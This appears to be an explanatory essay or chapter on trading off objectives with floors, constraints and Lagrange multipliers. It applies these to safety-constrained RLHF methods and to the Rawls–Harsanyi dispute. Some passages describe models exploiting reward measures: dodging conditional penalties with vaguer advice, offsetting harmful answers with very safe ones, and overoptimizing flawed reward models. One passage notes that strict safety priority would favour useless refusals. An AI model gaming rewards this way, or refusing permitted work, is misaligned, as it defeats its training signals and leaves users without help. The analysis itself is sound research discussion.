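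Writing the conditions into the criteria while keeping the flat sum raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Telling the judge about the dependencies therefore produced more than half of GEAR's gain without any change to the aggregation.

GEAR still adds up unlinked criteria, so an optimizer can trade one for another at a fixed rate, as under any weighted sum. It also cannot restore a criterion missing from the rubric or a dependency missing from the graph. The researchers audited a sample of links and found that 91.7 percent were valid, but they did not look for missing ones. Conditional penalties may also teach a model to avoid the condition. If the penalty for omitting a caution applies only to answers that give medical advice, a model can avoid it by giving vaguer advice, and only a separate criterion that rewards useful advice would discourage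 this.

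## Setting floors and constraints

A constraint rules out an answer that fails an essential criterion, however well it does on everything else, whereas a gate reduces its reward. The designer picks one quantity to maximize and sets limits on others, including floors, which are minimum values. The optimizer may choose only among outcomes that meet every limit.

A floor rules out any solution in which a component scores below it, however large the gains elsewhere. Above the floor, the constraint has no effect. The distance between a component's score and its floor is its slack, and the optimizer may give up all of it to improve the objective.

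### A floor of 40 at every clinic

Suppose the health authority maximizes the total score and requires every clinic to score at least 40. Bringing all four to 40 takes 360 of the 436 units. The optimizer then uses 60 units to raise D from 40 to 100 and the last 16 to add 8 points at B or C. A ends at 40, D ends at 100, and B and C share 88 points in any split that leaves neither below 40, for a total of 228. The floor reliably puts A at 40, which no weight in a plain weighted sum could do.

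A gains 10 points over its present score. B and C now total 108 points, so together they lose 20. One of the best allocations keeps B at 48 and lowers C from 60 to 40. The floor doesn't prevent this, because C still meets it.

### The price of a floor

Raising A by one point takes four units, which would otherwise add two points at B or C. Raising A's floor by one point therefore lowers the total by one point. The table shows how this loss changes as the authority raises the floor at all four clinics.

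| Floor | A | B and C | D | Total | Cost of one more point of floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 168 between them | 100 | 268 | 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 108 between them | 100 | 238 | 1 |
| 40 | 40 | 88 between them | 100 | 228 | 1 |
| 42 | 42 | 42 each | 100 | 226 | 5 |
| 45 | 45 | 45 each | 76 | 211 | 5 |
| 48.4 | 48.4 | 48.4 each | 48.4 | 193.8 | No higher floor is possible |

Raising the floor beyond 42 requires a larger sacrifice per point because B and C have no slack left. Giving A, B and C one more point each takes eight units, which have to come from D, so D loses eight points while the other three gain three in total.

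A Lagrange multiplier measures this price. To find it for A's floor of 40, add a term to the total:

L = x_A + x_B + x_C + x_D + λ(x_A − 40).

The multiplier λ is the amount by which the best total would rise if the floor were one point lower. Here it is 1, so A's overall weight is 2. A unit of resource then adds half a point to L whether it goes to A, B or C, so moving units among them would not raise L. If a floor has slack, its multiplier is 0, because lowering it would not change the best total.

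The same method can limit harm. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) steer a language model without retraining it, for example by sampling several answers and choosing the one with the highest r − λc. Here r is a reward for helpfulness and c is a score for harm. They call λ a "shadow price for harmfulness". In their model, raising λ never raises the average harm score of the best policy, so a simple search finds the right value. If the average harm score is within the limit without any penalty, λ is 0. Otherwise, λ is positive and the best policy is, on average, exactly as harmful as the limit allows.

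### A floor under an average

Now suppose the authority requires only that A and B average at least 40. The optimizer can choose scores of 0, 80, 88 and 100, for a total of 268. That is the highest total possible without any constraint, so the multiplier is 0. The requirement protects nobody, because B's 80 points satisfy it while A gets nothing.

Raising the required average does not help much. Even an average of 50 leaves A at 0, since B can reach 100. The authority would have to require an average of 70 to bring A to 40, and the optimizer would then put C at 0 and D at 76.

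Limits on averages or totals make sense when the harm adds up, as when several factories discharge into one river. They make less sense when each component belongs to a different person, because a high score at B does not help the patients at A.

### Very safe answers that offset unsafe ones

Language-model developers have run into the same problem. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. A cost above zero marks an answer as harmful, and safer answers get lower, negative costs.

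Their original goal was to maximize helpfulness while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Guaranteeing that for all possible answers is difficult with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0.

R is the reward, C is the cost, E means the average over prompts and answers, and d is a margin that the developer sets. Training alternates between improving the model and updating λ, the penalty on cost. The penalty grows while the average cost is over the limit and shrinks while it is under.

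*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". In its example, a model gives two answers, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful.

They also looked for the problem in training. In one experiment, the model's average cost was below zero from the start, but nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and training under the average constraint did not make it safer. In repeated runs with Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training, compared with only a few under the method that Peng and colleagues propose.

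### Penalizing only the harm

That method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging. If C⁺ is the larger of C and 0, the objective is

E[R] − λE[C⁺].

For the two answers above, the average of C⁺ is 2.5, and making the safe answer safer would not reduce it. Because C⁺ is never negative, its average can be zero only if it is zero for every answer. Requiring E[C⁺] to be zero is therefore the same as requiring every answer to be safe.

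In each batch, RePO trains the model on helpfulness alone for the safe answers and on a mixture of helpfulness and cost for the unsafe ones. The penalty λ never falls during training, though it has a cap.

A similar penalty works well for the clinics if the authority maximizes the plain total minus λ points for every point by which a clinic falls short of 40. Any λ above 1 puts A at exactly 40 and gives the same total as the floor. A point at A is worth more than 2 until A reaches 40 and only 1 after that, so the optimizer stops there. With an ordinary weight, a tiny change around 2 moved A from 0 to 84. Here λ only has to be larger than the amount the total falls for each point the floor rises, so the authority does not need to know that amount exactly.

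The next table gives the main results for language models. The cost model that supplied the training signal also scored the answers to prompts held out of training.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
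| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

With Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B had an average cost well below zero, yet nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe. On a different set of prompts, a separate judge, GPT-4o, also rated more of the RePO model's answers safe (68.6 percent, compared with 45.9 percent for Safe RLHF).

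The new penalty may not account for the whole difference between RePO and Safe RLHF, because the training runs also differed in other ways. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues compared RePO with a Safe RLHF model that other researchers had trained and released. For Llama3.2-3B, they used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO as for Safe RLHF. They nonetheless treat the comparison as a test of the penalty alone.

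### Objections to a limit on every answer

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also penalize only violations, but they take the average first. Their method, CS-RLHF, uses the penalty

λ × max(0, E[C] − d),

where d is now the highest average cost allowed. With costs of −10 and 5 and a limit of zero, this penalty is zero, while RePO's is 2.5λ. They chose the average deliberately, on the grounds that a limit on each answer would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". If training depended on the single worst answer, one unusual answer or one mistake by the cost model could determine the result, much as one wrong score can under maximin.

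This objection does not fully apply to RePO, which averages the violations instead of taking the largest. One bad answer in a batch of 128 contributes only a small part of the penalty. But false alarms are still a problem. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock. The answer said this was impossible without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this harmless answer as unsafe.

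Under RePO, such an error discourages a good answer however safe the other answers are, whereas under an average limit the other answers' low costs can offset it. This offsetting lets real harm through, but it also makes an average limit less sensitive to a poor cost model. A developer who limits every answer therefore needs a more accurate cost model.

Pandit and colleagues blame these errors partly on training the cost model with comparisons. When people compare two safe answers, they still have to mark one as more harmful. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. CS-RLHF trains its cost model on the labels alone, and the model's scores run from 0 to 1.

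This scale also limits how much safe answers can offset unsafe ones, because no answer can score below 0. If every score were exactly 0 or 1, the average would be the share of unsafe answers, and a limit of 0.05 would allow at most 5 percent of answers to be unsafe. How much harm an average can hide depends on how far below the limit its components can fall.

### Uncertain averages and bad tails

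Developers estimate an average cost from a sample, so a model can appear to meet a limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic estimate of cost and then tests it on prompts kept out of training. The model passes only if

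average cost + t × s/√m

is within the limit. Here m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t is a number that grows with the confidence required.

With 4,000 test answers, a standard deviation of 10 and 90 percent confidence, the safety margin is about 0.2. If the limit is zero, the measured average must therefore be about −0.2 or lower to pass, so −0.1 fails. In 30 trials with a small model at this confidence level, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If its true failure rate were 10 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be only about 4 percent.

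The guarantee covers the average cost, as measured by the cost model, on prompts like those in the test. It protects against sampling error but still lets low costs offset high ones. A model that produced costs of −10 and 5 in equal numbers would pass a large enough test because its average cost would be −2.5.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model's costs would be no higher than the reference model's at any quantile, so its median answer and its worst 5 percent would both be at least as safe. In practice, the method, called RAD, uses a weaker constraint. It adds up the improvements across quantiles, ignores any quantile that got worse, and requires the total to reach a set level.

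This weaker constraint still allows some compensation. Suppose the reference model gives three equally likely answers with costs of −10, 0 and 10, and the new model's costs are −45, 0 and 15. The safest answer improves by 35, which averages 11.7 over the three answers. That exceeds the level of 10 used in the experiments, even though the most harmful answer got worse. The paper acknowledges that the constraint does not by itself prove the new model is safer throughout, but says the reverse gaps usually shrink towards zero in training.

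The developer can reduce the problem by giving weight only to the most harmful answers, as expected shortfall does. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, this tail-weighted version gave safe answers 97 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF and 55 percent before safety training. Equal weights gave 92 percent, and concentrating the weight on one quantile, like a value-at-risk limit, gave 88 percent. The tail-weighted model had a higher average harm score than the Safe RLHF model, so ranking the two by that average would have favored the model with fewer safe answers. The tail-weighted model also had a lower helpfulness score from the reward model.

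### Ceilings on rewards

Constraints can also stop an optimizer from pushing a flawed measure too far. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies rewards that combine several reward models, each for a different aspect of good writing. Beyond some point, a higher score from any one model no longer means a better answer. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore set a ceiling for each score and used Lagrange multipliers as weights that change during training.

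Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) later found a weakness in this approach in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained language models on smaller reward models and used a larger one to stand in for human judgement. The ceiling kept the training reward near its threshold, but the larger model's score continued to change. A ceiling does not distinguish between answers that earn the same training reward but differ in quality.

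### Multipliers that never settle

Some training methods satisfy a constraint only on average over time. For example, the authority might set a floor of 40 for A alone and adjust the multiplier λ after each round, raising it when A is below 40 and lowering it when A is above. The optimizer then solves the whole problem again. A scores 0 whenever λ is below 1 and 84 whenever it is above 1. Because λ keeps crossing 1, A averages 40 over many rounds without ever scoring 40.

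Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that guarantees about the average of all the models produced during safety training are often not enough, because developers deploy the last one. Their method predicts the next change in both the model and the multipliers and uses the prediction to correct each update, which damps the oscillation. They prove that the last policy converges to the best one if training can assign any probabilities to the answers. For an actual neural network, they prove only that the last policy comes close to the best one, with a remaining error that depends on the network and the estimates.

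### When nothing meets every floor

A floor of 50 at all four clinics would take 450 units, 14 more than the authority has, so no allocation can meet it as a strict constraint. Penalizing shortfalls instead lets the optimizer return an answer, but the size of the penalty, λ, determines which clinics fall short and by how much. If λ is above 3, B, C and D each reach 50 and A reaches 46.5. If λ is between 1 and 3, the optimizer first raises D to 100 and leaves A at 34. If λ is below 1, A gets nothing.

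In all three cases, only A misses the floor, because each point there takes the most units. An authority that wanted the clinics to share the shortfall could instead minimize the largest shortfall at any one clinic, which would put all four at 48.4.

Proofs about Lagrange multipliers usually assume that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, which is called Slater's condition. Li and colleagues assume it for several floors at once. A limit on every answer is unlikely to satisfy it. RePO's version requires the average of C⁺ to be zero, and that average can't be negative, so no policy can meet the constraint with room to spare. This is one reason Peng and colleagues replace the ordinary multiplier with a penalty that only grows.

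If no policy meets the constraints, a multiplier that rises with every violation keeps rising. The other objectives then have less and less influence on training. Capping the multiplier prevents this, but the optimizer can then violate the limit if doing so improves the other objectives enough.

HC-RLHF reports failure more openly. If a model does not pass the safety test, the method returns "No Solution Found" and the developer decides what to do next. This outcome counts as safe in the theory, but the developer may then go back to the base model. If the base model has had no safety training, it could easily be more harmful than a model that narrowly failed the test.

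### Who sets the level

In experiments, people often like a floor combined with a high average, but someone still has to choose the floor. The table of trade-offs can help. The authority might reasonably stop at 42, because beyond that each further point on the floor lowers the total by five points instead of one. But patients may need a standard of 45, and the table only measures how much the total falls, not what patients need.

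A low floor can make a loss look acceptable. If the authority set the floor at 20, the optimizer would cut A from 30 to 20, and every clinic would still officially meet the standard. Using each clinic's present score as its floor would prevent any losses, but the optimizer would then give all 40 new units to D, and A would not improve. The scores would be 30, 48, 60 and 100. Their total would be 238, the same as with a common floor of 30, so protecting the present scores of B and C would not lower the total.

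In language-model training, several people set the level at different stages. For Safe RLHF, crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and the developers then chose the margin d. The user of HC-RLHF chooses both a limit and an acceptable chance of breaking it. With RAD, the developer chooses how much weight the worst answers get. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a medical system might have to allow almost no harmful answers, while a general assistant could allow more. RAD's standard also depends on the reference model, so a model that is much less harmful than a very harmful reference may still be too harmful.

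How answers are labelled unsafe can matter more than where the limit is set. Pandit and colleagues count an answer as unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's purpose, and they leave the question of intent to later work. A strict limit on unsafe answers would make a model withhold the same information from a locksmith's apprentice as from a burglar.

### Giving one objective absolute priority

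Some designers want safety to come first however much helpfulness is at stake. Lexical priority formalizes this by ranking outcomes on safety and using helpfulness only to break ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter of a word only when the first letters match. Leximin applies the same rule to scores sorted from lowest to highest instead of to named objectives.

If A's score had lexical priority over the total, the optimizer would raise A to 100, spend the remaining 36 units on D, and leave B and C at 0. A weight just above 4 on A gave the same result. When scores have limits, a large enough finite weight can therefore have the same effect as lexical priority.

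Lexical priority works better when the optimizer can fully satisfy the first objective. Suppose the first objective is to minimize the total shortfall below 40, and the second is to maximize the sum. Many allocations reduce the shortfall to zero, so the optimizer chooses the one with the largest sum among them, as it would with a floor of 40. If the first objective is instead a score that can always rise a little further, exact ties are rare and the second objective hardly ever matters.

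RePO comes close to this kind of priority. Peng and colleagues conclude that a language model should work on helpfulness only once all its answers are safe. Their training rule is less strict because it still gives an unsafe answer some credit for being helpful. That credit has a weight of 1/(1 + λ), which is one sixteenth when λ reaches the cap of 15 they used for Alpaca-7B.

Pandit and colleagues call harmlessness "non-negotiable", but they too use a finite penalty. If rewards range from 0 to R, their guarantee requires a penalty λ of at least R/ε to keep the average cost within ε of the limit. With rewards of up to 10 and a permitted excess of 0.01, λ must be at least 1,000. In practice, they use a moderate value and report that it keeps safety high.

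Strict priority for the lowest possible risk would probably make a model useless. Dai and colleagues note that a refusal can count as safe without helping the user. Almost any useful medical or legal answer carries a slightly higher risk of harm than a refusal, so strict priority would favor the refusal. A designer can avoid this by treating all risks below some tolerance as equal. The optimizer may then take any risk up to that tolerance for even a slightly more helpful answer.

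## Justifying the rule: utilitarian and maximin social choice

The health authority can calculate how much each clinic would lose under each rule, but not which losses it may impose. When the components are people, setting an exchange rate between them is a moral judgement. An authority that gives up four points at clinic D for one point at clinic A has judged that A's patients have the stronger claim. The best-known dispute over such judgements is between Harsanyi, who defended the sum, and Rawls, who defended priority for the worst-off.

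### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, restates an argument he first made in the 1950s. A wealthy capitalist who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, he would have to choose as if he had the same chance of ending up as any member of society, with that person's tastes as well as that person's circumstances. If there are n people and he maximizes expected utility, he ranks societies by

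(1/n) × u₁ + (1/n) × u₂ + … + (1/n) × uₙ,

which is average utility. With a fixed population, the sum gives the same ranking.

Suppose the four clinics have equal numbers of patients, and someone must choose an allocation without knowing which clinic they will attend. The allocation that maximizes the plain sum gives an average score of 67, but a one-in-four chance of attending a clinic that scores 0. The maximin allocation guarantees a score of 48.4. If the scores measured utility, Harsanyi's chooser would pick the first allocation because its average is higher.

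But Harsanyi means utility in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who inferred it from people's choices between gambles. Many patients would refuse a one-in-four risk of a clinic at 0, so their utility does not rise linearly with the score. If it were the logarithm of the score, the same argument would lead to the geometric mean's allocation, which leaves A at 28 instead of 0. Greater risk aversion would move the result further towards maximin. The argument therefore supports adding utilities, and a designer who uses it to justify adding raw scores also assumes that people are risk-neutral about those scores.

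### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955, Harsanyi published a second argument that does not need an imaginary chooser. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility, so a utility function uᵢ represents them.
- The social ranking of gambles satisfies the same axioms.
- If every person is indifferent between two gambles, the social ranking is indifferent too.

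The social ranking therefore maximizes a weighted sum, a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ. If the ranking also favours any gamble that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights are positive.

The two clinics that share a surgeon show what goes wrong under other rules. Dividing the surgeon's week between them brings both clinics to 45, while giving one the surgeon full time brings it to 100 and leaves the other at 0. Suppose these scores are the patients' utilities, and the authority could toss a coin to decide which clinic gets the surgeon permanently. Everyone's expected utility would be 50, so everyone would prefer the toss to the divided week. An authority that applied maximin to the final results would overrule this unanimous preference, because one clinic is sure to end at 0.

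The authority could instead apply maximin to expected utilities, which would favour the toss by 50 to 45. But once the coin had landed, the same rule would favour going back to the divided week. The rule violates the second premise because it ranks the toss above the divided week but ranks both possible results of the toss below it.

One reply is that a social ranking need not satisfy that premise. In 1967, Peter Diamond pointed out that if two people have equal claims to something indivisible, a sum of their utilities gives the same score to handing it to one of them and to tossing a coin. Many people think the toss is fairer, but no weighted sum can rank it above both outright gifts. The theorem also leaves the weights open, so it permits counting one person a hundred times as heavily as another. Equal weights require some way of comparing different people's utilities.

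Rawls objected that utilities inferred from gambles reflect people's attitudes to risk, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that they reflect how much people care about what they might win. On his view, someone who pays 5 dollars for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 dollars must consider the prize at least a thousand times as important as the 5 dollars. But a person who simply enjoys lotteries would buy the same ticket. Choices between gambles don't distinguish these two explanations, so the theorem does not establish that the utilities it adds measure how well people's lives go.

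### Rawls's case for the worst-off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing their own place in society. He called this situation the original position and the lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. Unlike Harsanyi, he gave the choosers no probabilities for the places they might occupy.

He argued that they would adopt two principles. The first guarantees everyone equal basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. The last requirement is the difference principle. Liberties and fair opportunity have strict priority over it, so a society may not improve the incomes of the poor by taking away their right to worship.

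The difference principle has a narrower scope than maximin over welfare. It applies to the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. It also measures advantage by primary goods, the things people need whatever their aims: rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* sets out three conditions under which Rawls thought it rational to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, cares relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with outcomes that nobody could accept. Rawls later gave the first condition only a minor role. The choice in the original position also binds people permanently, so someone who gambles and loses can't recover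 the loss. Rawls compared caution here to buying insurance, which even people who enjoy risk have reason to do. If they were born into a repressive society, they might never have the chance to gamble.

Rawls did not recommend maximin for choices in general. In his own counterexample, one gamble yields either 0 or n, and another yields either 1/n or 1. When n is 100, maximin requires choosing the gamble that yields 0.01 or 1 over the one that yields 0 or 100, which is absurd unless a person needs the guaranteed 0.01 to survive.

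The three conditions support guaranteeing a decent minimum better than they support raising the lowest position as far as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that maximin reasoning is no longer rational when the alternative is average utility with guaranteed liberties, opportunities and a social minimum, since the worst outcome is then tolerable. Rawls needed other arguments for the difference principle. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls maximin as a standard of equity and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things".

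Rawls also appealed to what he called the strains of commitment. People in the original position must agree in good faith to principles they will later live under. Those who do badly under the sum must accept poor prospects so that others, who may already be better off, can gain more. Rawls thought this demands too much benevolence and would make society less stable. His argument clearly counts against leaving clinic A at 0. It is weaker against a rule that keeps A at 42 and lets D reach 100, because A's patients then lose little compared with maximin.

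### Huge losses for a tiny gain

Harsanyi objected that maximin gives the worst-off person absolute priority, however little that person gains and however much everyone else loses. In one of his examples, two patients have pneumonia and a doctor has only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. The other has terminal cancer, and the drug would prolong his life by some months. On Harsanyi's reading, the difference principle requires the doctor to treat the cancer patient because he is worse off.

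The result for the clinics would be even more lopsided if each point at A took 400 units instead of 4. Maximin would then bring every clinic to about 1.1 points. Compared with the plain sum, A would gain about 1.1 points and the other three would lose about 265 in total.

In one of his two answers to this kind of example, Rawls appealed to Immanuel Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. He thought a society violates this principle when it passes over one person because another would benefit more. Harsanyi replied that using someone as a means involves using their body or abilities, whereas the cancer patient is only denied a drug to which he had no prior right. He added that if a denial did count, it would be a worse violation to deny the healthy patient a cure for the sake of a small benefit to someone else.

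Rawls's other answer was that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which does not apply to how a doctor treats patients or a university its students. Harsanyi thought this defence "singularly inept". He argued that a government dividing medical resources between those who would benefit most and those who are most hopelessly ill faces the same choice as a doctor, but for hundreds of thousands of people, and that Rawls had not explained at what number the moral principles change.

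Harsanyi is right that the number of people involved can't by itself determine whether maximin applies, but Rawls's restriction also concerns what is being distributed and by whom. The difference principle compares people's shares of primary goods under whole systems of institutions, and a cancer patient may have a large share of those goods. The antibiotic example is therefore a poor counterexample to Rawls's principle, though a good one to maximin over welfare. For the same reason, Rawls gives a designer little support for applying maximin to clinic scores or to the predictions of several reward models.

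Philosophers disagree about which institutions belong to the basic structure. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some include only legally coercive institutions, which leaves out private corporations, while others decide by how profound an institution's effects are. A company whose AI system influences who gets work or credit might be included under the second view but not the first.

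Both rules can also give extreme results when applied across generations. As Harsanyi acknowledges, Frank Ramsey's 1928 calculations implied that a utilitarian society might have to save well over half its income for its descendants. The difference principle would require no saving, because later generations will probably be richer. Rawls avoided this result by adding a separate savings principle. Harsanyi argued that people born into abundance would gain less from extra income than Ramsey's utility functions suggest, so utilitarianism would require less saving than Ramsey calculated.

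Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two disagree about moral ideals rather than technical questions of decision theory. Rawls's chooser represents ideals of autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal probabilities represent an ideal of impersonality. This seems right, because whether to let the chooser use probabilities depends on whether one person's gain can compensate for another's loss in the way that it can compensate for their own.

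### Priority and sufficiency

Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, take a position between the two. They maximize

g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ),

where g rises with utility but ever more slowly. Power means with p below 1 give such rankings. A utilitarian can also favour the poor, on the grounds that an extra dollar does more for them. The prioritarian goes further and gives priority to a worse-off person even when both people would gain equally in utility. An allocation doesn't reveal which view produced it, because the geometric mean of the clinic scores could come from a utilitarian who thinks utility is logarithmic or from a prioritarian who takes the scores as utilities and applies a logarithmic g.

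Harsanyi's objection has less force against prioritarianism. A prioritarian can give the antibiotic to the healthy patient, since a full recovery outweighs a few extra months unless g is very steep. The coin toss is still a problem, because if g is the square root, the divided week scores 13.4 and either result of the toss scores 10. A prioritarian who judges final results therefore also chooses the divided week, even though everyone prefers the toss.

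Sufficientarians hold that what matters is that people have enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended this view in 1987 and thought that inequality as such had no moral importance. The view can lead to quite different objectives. One is to maximize the number of people who have enough, but this is a threshold count, which rewards giving up on whoever is furthest below the threshold. Another is to give shortfalls absolute priority and then maximize the sum, which resembles a floor and protects clinic A much better. With either objective, someone has to decide how much is enough, and a gain just below that level can matter far more than the same gain just above it.

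### What each rule has to know

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have no natural unit or zero. Doubling all of a person's utilities, or adding 10 to them, leaves that person's choices between gambles unchanged but can change the social ranking of outcomes.

| Change to the numbers | X: Ann, Ben | Y: Ann, Ben | Sum prefers | Maximin prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 2 | 5, 5 | X (11 to 10) | Y (5 to 2) |
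| Double Ben's | 9, 4 | 5, 10 | Y (15 to 13) | Y (5 to 4) |
| Add 10 to Ben's | 9, 12 | 5, 15 | X (21 to 20) | X (9 to 5) |
| Take square roots of both people's | 3, 1.414 | 2.236, 2.236 | Y (4.472 to 4.414) | Y (2.236 to 1.414) |

The sum compares Ann's loss of 4 from moving to Y with Ben's gain of 3. Doubling Ben's numbers makes his gain 6 and reverses the ranking. Adding 10 to his numbers changes neither the gain nor the loss, so the sum needs a common unit but not a common zero.

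Maximin compares levels. Adding 10 to Ben's numbers makes Ann the worse-off person in both outcomes and reverses maximin's ranking. Tripling them would do the same, because it also changes his levels. But any transformation that keeps everyone's levels in the same order, such as taking the square root of all four numbers, leaves the ranking unchanged. Someone using maximin has to know who is worse off, but not by how much. A prioritarian generally has to know both levels and differences.

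Harsanyi defended comparisons of utility between people by arguing that the same psychological laws govern everyone. If I had your biology and your history, I would presumably have your preferences, so comparing your utility with mine amounts to comparing my present life with another I might have had. He admitted that such comparisons are often mistaken, but people make them whenever they decide which friend needs their time more. His argument explains what a comparison means but doesn't provide a method for making one.

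Suppose we rescale everyone's utilities so that each person's worst possible outcome is 0 and their best is 1. If X and Y were the only possibilities, Ann would have 1 for X and 0 for Y, Ben would have 0 for X and 1 for Y, and the sums would tie even if one of them cared far more than the other. Harsanyi agreed with Rawls that this method needs arbitrary moral assumptions. A developer who rescales several reward models to run from 0 to 1 makes the same assumptions.

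Rawls's primary goods reduce the problem of comparing how well off people are, since incomes are easier to compare than satisfactions. They don't remove it, because ranking people by several primary goods requires a weighted index. Even Harsanyi thought maximin could be a useful approximation in work on taxation, where it depends less on detailed comparisons of utility.

### Axioms that lead to each rule

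In the 1970s, economists worked out which premises lead to each rule. They usually assumed that the ranking of outcomes depends only on people's utilities, that exchanging two people's positions makes no difference, that a gain to one person that harms nobody is an improvement, and that the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on what other outcomes are available.

Peter Hammond added a premise now called Hammond equity. Suppose two outcomes differ only for two people, and the same person is worse off than the other in both. Under Hammond equity, the better outcome is the one that is better for that person, however much the other loses. Together with the earlier premises, this implies leximin. The premise is very strong. If A's score rises from 30 to 31 while D's falls from 100 to 32, the change counts as an improvement because A is below D both times. Anyone moved by Harsanyi's examples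 will reject the premise, so the result is more useful for clarifying what leximin involves than for justifying it.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that a premise about information leads to the sum. They required the ranking to stay the same when someone adds a constant to one person's utilities in every outcome, as befits a world in which nobody can compare levels. A small case shows why only the sum remains:

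1. Suppose that utilities of 8 for Ann and 2 for Ben are better than 5 each.
2. Subtract 3 from all of Ann's utilities and add 3 to all of Ben's. By the premise about information, 5 each is then better than 2 for Ann and 8 for Ben.
3. Exchanging positions makes no difference, so 2 and 8 are as good as 8 and 2. It follows that 5 each is better than 8 and 2, which contradicts step 1.

Assuming that 5 each is better leads to a similar contradiction, so the two must be equally good. Any two outcomes with the same total are therefore tied, and an outcome with a higher total is better because someone can gain without anyone losing.

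They also considered the opposite case, in which levels are comparable but differences are not. If the ranking also ignores people unaffected by a choice, only two rules remain: leximin and its mirror image, which gives absolute priority to the best-off. A very modest concern for equality rules out the mirror image. A designer's choice of rule is therefore limited by what can be measured, even before any moral argument. An authority that can reliably measure both levels and differences has more rules to choose from, and these theorems do not determine which it should use.

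### What groups choose behind a veil

Experimenters have tested what people choose when they don't know their own position. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested whether groups would agree unanimously and whether they would settle on the difference principle. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports a larger series of later experiments with students in Florida, Maryland, Manitoba and Poland.

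The students discussed four principles for distributing income: maximizing the lowest income, maximizing the average, maximizing the average subject to a floor, and maximizing the average subject to a limit on the range of incomes. In most of the experiments, each student then received an income class at random. In others, pay depended on a task the students knew nothing about when they chose.

| Principle | Groups that chose it |
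|---|---|
| Highest average with a floor | 63 |
| Highest average | 10 |
| Highest average with a limited range | 7 |
| Highest possible floor | 1 |

Only one of the 81 groups chose the difference principle. Researchers in Poland, then under communist rule, replicated the experiment, and 9 of the 12 groups there chose a floor. In the comparable North American experiments, all 14 groups did. The discussions focused on how to keep people from destitution without removing the incentive to work. One student wanted to be rich but did not want to feel that others were going hungry.

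The groups agreed much less about the level of the floor. The 61 that gave a figure set it between 2,000 and 24,000 dollars a year. It averaged about 11,000 dollars in North America, slightly above the hypothetical poverty line of 10,000, and nearly 20,000 in Poland. The students' backgrounds did not predict which principle a group chose, but their attitudes to redistribution accounted for 44 percent of the variation in the floors. Not knowing their own prospects seems to have led the students to agree on the form of the rule but not on its most important number, the level of the floor.

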